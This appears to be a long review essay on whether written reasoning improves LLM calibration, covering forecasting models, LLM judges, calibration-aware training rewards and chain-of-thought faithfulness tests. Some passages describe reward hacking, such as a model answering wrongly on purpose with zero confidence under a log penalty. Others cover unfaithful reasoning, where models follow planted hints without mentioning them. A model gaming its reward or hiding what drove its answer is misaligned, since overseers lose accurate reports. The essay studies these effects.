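In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in the usual way for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. From low to high effort, accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose more.

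The most quoted finding concerns questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude as effort increased. Accuracy is zero by definition, so calibration error equals average confidence, which means o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers.

More reasoning can raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers even if the model stays perfectly calibrated, so this finding is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right. After more reasoning, it is 80% confident in each and gets 80 right. Calibration is perfect both times, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.16, but the model's confidence rose from 60% to 80% on the 20 questions it got wrong both times. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because it covers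 right and wrong answers together.

Mei and colleagues also compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence level with prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence level for each step, or several candidate answers. On average across four reasoning models, the choice of prompt made little difference to calibration. When a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the first copy's reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude. A neutral request to review the reasoning sometimes increased overconfidence.

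In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest that models grow more confident in wrong answers because they commit to a hypothesis in their first few words, and everything they write afterwards tends to agree with it. If a model judges its confidence by how consistent the text is, its confidence will rise with length even when the hypothesis is wrong. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 47 trick questions and prompts asking for different amounts of reasoning.

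| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences first | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step-by-step solution | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The last two columns contradict each other. Expected calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the overall gap but not in the error. The gap for direct answers is 0.493, so their error must be at least that, not the 0.044 listed. If the gaps are right, calibration was worst without reasoning and best with the most reasoning, the opposite of the drift described in the paper's title. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, while accuracy rose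 by 28 points. The rise in accuracy also conflicts with the proposed mechanism, in which later reasoning cannot correct a wrong first hypothesis.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other limits. Only 42% of the replies were usable, and an uncertain model may be less likely to give a clear answer and a number. They also tested a larger model, but only without reasoning. The mechanism could still be real, but this experiment gives little reason to think so.

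### When the model decides how long to think

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) looked at how long models reasoned when no length was set. On two sets of science questions, longer reasoning generally went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. Calibration error showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models.

This doesn't contradict the finding that a larger reasoning budget made Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses more confident. Models tend to reason for longer when a question is hard, so differences between long and short responses may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the reasoning. To measure the effect of extra reasoning, researchers have to vary its length on the same questions.

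Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar link between length and confidence on questions with several correct answers. In one task the model had to list every course timetable that satisfied a set of constraints, and in another it had to list every subset of some numbers that added up to a target. It then gave a confidence from 0 to 100, which Guan and colleagues compared with recall, the share of valid solutions the model had found.

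On the timetables, models that wrote short steps had calibration errors above 78%. Models with long reasoning had lower errors, in single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the open models. As the problems got harder, the stated confidence of the models with long reasoning fell, while that of the models with short steps stayed high even though their recall dropped.

Judging confidence against recall may exaggerate the overconfidence, because a model can list only correct solutions and still miss most of them. On the subset task, 86% of the solutions Qwen3-8B gave with long reasoning were correct, but it found only 21% of all solutions. Its calibration error of 68% implies an average confidence of about 90%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. That is far too high if it means confidence in having found every solution, but about right if it means confidence that the listed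 solutions are correct.

Forecasters face the same difficulty when a question doesn't list the possible outcomes. Their probability for one outcome depends on which alternatives they have thought of, and reasoning at length about the first one may not help them think of others. Pooling Qwen3-8B's answers from 32 repeated runs raised its recall on the timetables from 10% to 50% and cut its calibration error from 77% to 64%.

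### Sorting out the disagreement

The studies differ in all three respects at once:

| Study | What changed | Questions | Standard of truth | Calibration with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | The model, or the text of its reasoning | Facts and exams | Known answers | Better |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking budget | Climate and cancer evidence | Experts' labels | Larger overestimates |
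| Mei and colleagues | Reasoning effort | Facts and exams | Known answers | Better on average, worse on hard facts |
| Zeng and colleagues | The model's training | Maths, science, logic and facts | Known answers | Better, except on facts for smaller models |
| Guan and colleagues | The model, or its thinking mode | Puzzles with several solutions | Share of solutions found | Better |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | The prompt | Trick questions | Known answers | Unclear |

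Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both compared the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions with known answers, but got opposite results. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model had a lower calibration error, at 0.042 against 0.129 on TriviaQA and 0.195 against 0.297 on NonambigQA. Zeng and colleagues found that it had a higher one, at 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA, which asks about recent facts.

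The two studies' results most likely differ because the second used harder questions. The reasoning model got 73% and 49% right in the first study, but only 7% and 36% in the second. A model that rarely states a confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, but it is bound to be badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

Reasoning models also decline to answer much less often. Across the two factual sets in Zeng and colleagues' study, the ordinary 32B model declined 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times. On questions both answered, each got about 17% right, but the reasoning model still had the higher calibration error (0.640 against 0.591), so declining less often does not fully explain its worse calibration. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on questions both answered, so the problem may be limited to smaller models.

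However, the reasoning model had not become noticeably worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.611 against 0.615 on SimpleQA and 0.769 against 0.732 on FreshQA. Its confidence was too high overall, but a formula fitted to past answers could lower it.

Calibration can also improve entirely because the answers get better. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 9.7% for the ordinary model to 65.7% for the reasoning model, while calibration error fell from 0.752 to 0.240. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, or about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model. On that assumption, calibration error fell because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

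Reasoning has produced small gains in forecasting accuracy at best. If confidence stays high without a matching rise in accuracy, calibration will not improve as it did in mathematics. The trivia results are more hopeful for forecasters, because reasoning improved the model's confidence estimates even though accuracy barely changed. But a model can check a trivia answer against other facts from its training data, which cannot include the outcome of an event that has not happened yet.

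### What training rewards

The usual all-or-nothing reward for training reasoning models does not depend on whether they state their confidence accurately. It also encourages guessing, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Damani explains that under standard training a model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure". The new reward subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer, $c = 0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence,

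$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

As with the Brier score itself, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing from choosing a bad answer just because its confidence would be easier to judge.

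Not every proper scoring rule has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Brier penalty works because it has an upper limit, and the logarithmic penalty does not. Suppose the model gets 1 for a right answer, minus a logarithmic penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) ,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. An answer that the model knows to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns exactly 0. On any question where it is less than 65% sure, the model would therefore do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

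*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a toy task in which a model predicted which of several options would come next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration error and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy was also zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real predictions, of which 34.4% were right, and its calibration error was 0.02.

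Theory and measurement partly disagree about how ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards affects calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* states that these rewards often make it worse. But in Zeng and colleagues' study, further training of this kind, on mathematics and code, generally improved calibration on reasoning questions. For example, calibration error on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.217 in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to 0.174 in Skywork-32B, which was trained from it. Confidence can rise or fall when the reward ignores it, so the result may depend on the model and the task.

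*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* applied these ideas to forecasting. It trained OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B, mainly on about 52,000 questions that other models generated from news articles. One example was which country would host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. The researchers compared three training rewards on 207 later questions.

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence was so inaccurate that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. The reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* did much better, but the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. This is because the model has almost nothing to gain from looking for an answer it is unlikely to get right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores 0.1², or 0.01, on average, while "Unknown" scores 0.

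The third reward added another point for a right answer, which raised the expected reward for an honest 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on stated confidence, so stating confidence honestly still earns the highest expected reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved while the Brier score got no worse. Forecasters don't face this problem on yes-or-no questions, because they can't avoid the question by naming an outcome that is certain to be wrong.

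One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Midway through, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it answered China with 30% confidence and mentioned India as another possible target. All three answers were wrong, so its score improved from −0.72 to −0.09 only because its confidence fell.

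In another reply, the model wrote that it needed to be honest about its confidence to maximise its Brier score and then settled on 60%. It had evidently learned something about how its trainers scored it, but this gave it no further information about the event.

Accuracy also improved, rising from 19.3% to 22.4% in a smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions. The better calibration carried over to SimpleQA and two sets of exam questions, none of which involve forecasting. Either general caution or a better ability to recognize wrong answers could explain this. Comparing AUROC before and after training would help distinguish between these explanations.

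*UCPO*, a 2026 paper on training models to express uncertainty, reports that existing rewards for calibration can lead to overconfidence and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted.

The three versions of OpenForecaster all reasoned before they answered, so comparing them shows the effect of the reward, not of the reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train two models with the same reward, one with reasoning and one without. An easier test would be to remove the trained model's reasoning and ask for its confidence again, as Yoon and colleagues did with trivia questions. Forecasts could give a very different result, because Sarfati and colleagues found that one trained forecaster's confidence was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

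## How written reasoning narrows the spread of possible answers

Sharpening occurs when reasoning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. A model that answers the same question twice may write two different arguments and arrive at two different probabilities. The risk is that someone who reads only one argument sees a firm conclusion and can't tell how easily the model could have reached another.

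### One text out of many

Let $r$ stand for a reasoning text that the model might write. The overall chance of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r) ,$$

where $P(r)$ is the chance that the model writes that text and $P(\text{answer} \mid r)$ is the chance of the answer once it has. The sum covers every text the model might write, but someone who asks once sees only one of its terms.

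Suppose that 60% of a model's possible texts about an event lead to a forecast of 95%, and the other 40% lead to a forecast of 5%. The average forecast is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. If the event's true chance is also 59%, the expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average over all the texts (59%) | 0.242 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 95% | 0.372 |
| One text drawn at random | 0.436 |

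A single text does far worse than saying 50% to everything, even though the texts as a whole point to exactly the right number.

A majority vote among many texts would always report 95%. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) traces majority voting to Xuezhi Wang and others, who showed in 2023 that sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer makes models much more accurate on reasoning benchmarks. Voting works well in mathematics because if 60% of the texts reach the correct total, a vote among enough of them will almost always select it. In a forecast, the other 40% may contain good reasons for doubt, which a vote would discard.

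Sharpening can be a problem even when the forecast is moderate. After writing its reasoning, a model may be almost certain to answer "60%", when it might have been just as certain to answer "20%" after writing different reasoning.

For a numerical answer $A$, the total spread is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid r)] + \mathrm{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[A \mid r]) .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid r)]$ is the average variance in the answer after the model has written a text, and $\mathrm{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[A \mid r])$ is the variance in the mean answer between texts. In the example, the first term is zero, and the second corresponds to a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. Someone who inspected the model's token probabilities after one text would see all the probability on one answer.

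A direct answer has its own distribution, which may differ from this sum. But the model hasn't written any reasoning that would commit it to a conclusion, so its token probabilities show the whole spread of possible answers at once.

### Models that rate text

The clearest measurements of sharpening come from models that judge text by scoring or comparing it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three much smaller models. In the simplest setting, the judge scored two responses to the same request separately, from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. The higher-scoring response counted as the judge's choice, and the researchers compared these choices with human preferences.

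They calculated the score for each response in two ways. One method took the score that the model was most likely to write. The other took the mean of all nine possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. If the model gives a 7 a 60% chance and an 8 a 40% chance, the response scores 7 by the first method and 7.4 by the second.

In every comparison that Wang and colleagues reported, the score distributions of both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were wider without written reasoning than with it. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale without reasoning and about 0.3 points with it (0.103 and 0.039 when scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

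The accuracy of these scores on RewardBench depended on the reasoning and on how the researchers read the scores:

| Judge | Likeliest score, with steps | Likeliest score, direct | Mean score, with steps | Mean score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

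Removing the reasoning steps raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. For GPT-4o, removing them lowered accuracy with the most likely score.

Ties explain much of this. Without steps, Llama's most likely scores for the two responses were equal in 35% of pairs. In 69% of these ties, the response with the higher mean score was the one people preferred. The spread of scores therefore held information about slight preferences. That information is lost when only the most likely score is used, and it was largely lost when the model wrote an explanation first.

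When Wang and colleagues used the mean, direct answers were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases across all the scoring tests, including some in which the judge scored both responses in one prompt. The 40 cases come from four models, two ways of scoring and five sets of questions, so they are far from independent. The study also used one explanation prompt per setting and one text per judgement, in which the model chose the most likely word at each step.

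With only one text, the study can't show whether the uncertainty disappeared or now appears as differences between texts. If GPT-4o's total spread stayed at 0.103, the average scores from different texts would need a standard deviation of about 0.095, since 0.103² − 0.039² ≈ 0.095². Averaging the score distributions from several texts could then recover most of the lost spread.

The smaller models were more accurate with steps when they had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them. On MT-Bench, another set of human preferences, Prometheus-2-7B chose correctly 75.4% of the time with steps and 33.4% without. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with steps and 68.6% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a small model, so the help from reasoning outweighs the information lost to sharpening. GPT-4o did slightly better without steps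 on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. Prometheus's best result on MT-Bench, 81.6%, still came from scoring each response directly.

Direct scores also take less compute. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a model to judge hundreds of thousands of short texts. The model agreed more with human raters when it gave the score before the explanation. The study needed only the score, so it could leave out the explanation and cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

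### Judges that improve when they reason

Other studies from 2025 found that reasoning made judges better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off. In the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and used 1.8 times as much computation. Combining three direct verdicts used three times as much computation as one and raised accuracy by less than a point.

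These results differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length, while Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a brief explanation. The task also matters. Nearly all of the 4B model's gain came from the benchmark's mathematics and code section (from 77.1% to 96.1%) and its section of deliberately difficult comparisons (from 60.1% to 78.8%). Written steps are good for checking calculations. On safety questions, the judge did better with a written list of criteria (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%).

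Jayarao and colleagues' scoring also favoured reasoning, because they recorded which response the judge chose but not how close the choice was. When Wang and colleagues scored comparisons of two responses this way, Llama scored 10.0 points higher with steps than without. The gap shrank to 5.6 points when they used the full distribution. Combining three verdicts in the Qwen3 test could not recover much of the lost information, because the sampling settings dropped unlikely answers, so the model would always give a verdict that had a probability of at least 80%.

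*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the consistency of LLM judges rather than their accuracy. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders. A consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first. When prompted to give a verdict without an explanation, most models became less consistent. On close comparisons, one Qwen3 model got 52% worse, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved.

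Each verdict in that test came from newly generated text, so separate explanations must have led to the same verdict more often than separate direct answers did. This makes a judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If a judge picks one response 55% of the time, two of its verdicts will match about half the time, but if it picks that response 95% of the time, they will match about 90% of the time, even if the response is the worse one. Across models, though, Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges also made more errors, so consistency is at least a useful clue to accuracy.

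Training a model to reason can also make it a less consistent judge. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's separate scores for two responses conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. The conflict rate was 29.7% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 58.8% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. Using a finer scale and taking the mean of the model's score distribution reduced conflicts for both models, and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B it reduced them from 23.3% to 14.9%.

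### When the right answer is a spread

A narrower spread of answers may do little harm when judges only have to pick one winner, as they usually do, but a forecaster has to report how much doubt remains. In the closest test to forecasting that involves judges, a model predicts how a group of people will divide over a question, such as whether a post is hateful.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the most disputed items, the reasoning models predicted the division of opinion among annotators more closely than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But step-by-step prompts helped the chat models in 70% of comparisons. Written steps therefore do not always hide disagreement, especially when the prompt asks the model to consider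 it, as it did here.

Ni and colleagues also compared asking the model what share of people would choose a label with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On the disputed items, asking for the share worked better in 98% of comparisons. A model that correctly estimates a 60–40 split should name the majority label all ten times, which makes the split look like 100–0. In forecasting, a model that assigns an event a 70% chance may likewise answer "yes" on every run, so it is better to ask for a probability each time and average the results.

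Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied which part of a model's answer distribution the written reasoning controls. They used pairs of short statements that 100 people had labelled, for example by whether one followed from the other. Seven reasoning models answered before and after reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every possible label. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the model's distribution was closer to the distribution of people's labels after reasoning. Forcing the models to answer before they had reasoned may exaggerate the gain, but the result is still evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes a distribution worse.

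Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning texts of the others. The choice of text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, which depends only on the top label. It explained just 9% to 22% of the variation in how well the whole distribution matched people's answers, and most of the rest depended on which model read the text.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because reasoning texts often end by stating a conclusion, and the models may have copied it. On one set of statements, the text's share was 65% when the models had read nine-tenths of it, and rose to 99.5% only with the last tenth. Still, the result suggests that when answers are averaged, sampling more texts from one model can vary the top answer but may not change how the model spreads the remaining probability.

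### Averaging over several reasoning texts

The remedy for a forecast that depends on one text is to sample several texts, ask for a probability after each, and take the mean. In the 60/40 example, the expected Brier score with $K$ texts is

$$0.242 + \frac{0.194}{K} .$$

Two texts give 0.339, which already beats always saying 95%. Five give 0.281 and ten give 0.261.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of texts, as *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) points out, and majority voting in mathematics brings smaller and smaller gains and can eventually become less accurate. If one reasoned forecast takes 1,000 tokens, ten take 10,000, plus ten rounds of searching if each run does its own research. Averaging direct answers takes much less computation. When a provider reveals token probabilities, one call may be enough to compute the mean of the numbers the model might have written. This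 is another reason to compare the methods at equal computation before crediting the steps with an improvement.

Combining forecasts also improves accuracy in forecasting tests, but by far less than in the example. With Alur and colleagues' search-based forecaster, a single forecast scored 0.1182 on ForecastBench (lower is better), while the mean of ten scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the score improved sharply from one forecast to five and only slightly more by fifteen.

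The gain of 0.0042 implies that repeated forecasts of the same question had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with 44 in the example. The standard deviation was about 10 points for Yuan and colleagues' forecaster. Both systems searched separately on each run, so neither figure shows the effect of the reasoning alone.

Disagreement between the runs can also show what to investigate. Alur and colleagues had a model find where the ten forecasts disagreed, search for evidence to resolve the differences, and replace the mean only if it was highly confident in the change. This scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain mean.

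Averaging forecasts does not combine the separate evidence behind them. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two texts each contain a different, independent reason to raise its chance to 70%. The mean forecast is 70%, but the two reasons together justify about 84%. Alur and colleagues' averages were too cautious, perhaps for this reason or because each forecast was already too cautious. Rescaling the averages, which turned 80% into about 92%, improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain was larger than the gain from averaging, which suggests that overconfidence from sharpening was not this system's main problem.

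Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the texts share. If the true chance in the 60/40 example were 30%, the average forecast would still be 59%, and its expected score would be 0.294, worse than always forecasting 50%. Averaging more texts would only bring the model's forecast closer to that wrong number.

Contradictions between related forecasts give some idea of how common shared errors are. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs reduced contradictions by 42% on a measure based on whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, and by 53% on one based on whether a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. If the contradictions had come only from independent random variation, averaging should have reduced them by about two-thirds or more, so some must come from errors that the model repeats on every run.

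Combining different models could remove errors that only one of them makes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), the best single model in a group of nine had a Brier score of 0.153, and the best weighted combination of two models scored 0.137. Diversity probably doesn't explain all of this gain. The two weights add up to only 0.79, so when both models give a probability of 50%, the combination gives about 40%. A similar correction might have improved a single model whose probabilities were too high overall. Picking the best of 36 possible pairs could also make the gain look larger than it is.

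Combining different models may also help little because their forecasts are too similar. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches. Their probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, when the individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and the average was not significantly better than any of them. Agreement isn't necessarily a flaw, since seven perfect forecasters would also agree, but averaging changes little when forecasts are this similar. Averaging repeated runs of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model may also change little, because its answer was largely fixed in advance.

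## Whether the forecast depends on the written steps

If a model settles its forecast before it reasons, the written steps tell a reader little about where the number came from. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers change one thing and see what happens to the answer. In the Frontier Airlines forecast, a model wrote about cash, debt and a rival's bankruptcy before settling on 10%. Researchers could test that reasoning in three ways:

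- Leave the reasoning empty, so that the model has to answer at once. If this forced answer is also about 10%, the model didn't need the written steps to reach it.
- Alter the reasoning, for example by changing $889 million of liquidity to $89 million, and let the model continue from there. If the forecast stays at 10%, it didn't depend on that step.
- Alter the evidence, for example by taking the article about the rival's bankruptcy out of the prompt. If the forecast moves but the reasoning reads as before, the reasoning left out something that mattered.

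A matching forced answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. A model may be able to reach the same number in two ways, just as a person can either remember that 7 × 8 is 56 or work it out.

### Tests on questions with known answers

In an early experiment described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Turpin and others gave a model worked examples that hinted at a particular answer. The model's answers followed the hint, but its reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention the hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, which found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time.

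Lanham and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They took an Anthropic model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests and either cut it short or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer to that question clearly depended on the steps.

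The table shows four of the eight tests. The middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

| Test | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
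| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

A model's answer can depend on its written steps without benefiting from them. On the logic test, the model often followed its reasoning but scored only a point higher with it, and on HellaSwag the reasoning lowered its score. A forecast could likewise depend heavily on written steps that make it worse.

The model hardly used its reasoning on easy science questions, which it got 96% right with or without it. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a smaller model's answers more often than the full-sized model's. When a forced answer matches, it may therefore mean only that the model could already do the task.

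Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to make answers depend more on the written steps by splitting questions into sub-questions. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model either answered all the sub-questions in one reply or answered each in a separate call that left out the original question.

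| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Effect of a misleading hint on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form steps | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one reply | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 |

Answering each sub-question in a separate call made the final answer depend most on the sub-answers and kept out most of the hint's influence, but lowered accuracy by about four points. When the sub-questions were answered in a single reply, the final answer followed the text more closely than with free-form steps, but the hint was more harmful, presumably because it had already influenced the text.

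### A forecaster with its reasoning left empty

Sarfati and colleagues ran the forced-answer test on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast. The questions are open-ended, such as where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. For most questions, the prompt also includes about five news articles.

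The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt and collected ten forced answers and ten ordinary ones for each question.

| Questions | News articles in the prompt | Forced answer matched the usual one | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set (302) | Yes | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 (491) | Yes | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 (330) | Few or none | 56% | 0.78 |

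The 67% match rate seems higher given how often reasoned answers disagree with one another. In Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller model from the same family, the share of reasoned answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30% as sampling randomness increased. The 32B model may be more consistent, but some of its mismatches would probably have occurred between two reasoned answers as well.

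Averaged over the ten runs on each question, stated confidence was about the same with and without reasoning, with no systematic shift up or down. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with reasoning on the test set, and the gain was smaller on the other two. If the 32B model is overconfident throughout, as the 8B model mostly is, this gain at unchanged confidence would reduce its calibration error by only about two points. Sarfati and colleagues don't report Brier scores for this comparison.

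About 200 of the 302 forced answers were wrong. After reasoning, the model corrected 4% of these, or about eight, and kept the same wrong answer in 72%. It must have moved to a different wrong answer in the remaining 24%, so only one in seven of the changes was a correction.

The 72% also suggests that the overall agreement of 67% may be too low. If reasoning kept 72% of the wrong answers but only 67% of all answers, it must have overturned more than 40% of the right ones, and accuracy would have fallen sharply. The two figures must come from different ways of comparing answers. Overall agreement would be about 80% by the method that gave the 72%.

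The researchers also read the probabilities of the possible forced answers directly from the model. Reasoning concentrated more probability on one answer for 67% of the questions, the sharpening described earlier. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the candidates, and in those cases weighing the candidates more carefully could not have helped.

### Where reasoning helped

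Sarfati and colleagues sorted the test questions into thirds by how widely the forced answers were spread. They conclude that reasoning helps most at middling uncertainty, but their figures only partly support this:

| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 54% | 56% |
| Middling | 35% | 39% |
| Wide | 9% | 13% |

The most uncertain third gained as many points as the middle one. Each third has about 100 questions, so a gain of four points is only about four questions. The differences between the thirds could easily be chance. The three gains average 3.3 points, more than the 1.9 reported for the same questions, so this analysis probably scored the forced answers differently too.

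They then trained a simple classifier to decide from the forced answers whether the model should reason at all. It saved 30% to 47% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about a point of always reasoning. The saving is useful to anyone paying for the tokens, but staying that close is easy when dropping the reasoning entirely lowers accuracy by only about two points.

### Why the answer might already be there

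The most important missing comparison is with the model before its forecasting training, because that training could have produced the match. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes such training, which uses the same set of questions and makes a model's better-scoring responses more likely. After some 50,000 questions, a model might learn to give immediately the answer it used to reach by reasoning. The forecast would then depend heavily on reasoning done during training, even if the written reasoning added little.

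Two findings support this indirectly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on correct answers alone lowered a measure of faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. In the study of research ideas described earlier, training also closed most of the gap between answering directly and reasoning first. Running forced answers on the original model, and again at intervals during training, would test this directly. If the match rose from 40% to 67%, training would be responsible for much of it.

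General-purpose reasoning models also settle on some answers early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at points throughout their reasoning: making the model answer immediately, reading the answer from its internal state with a trained classifier called a probe, and having another model read the text so far.

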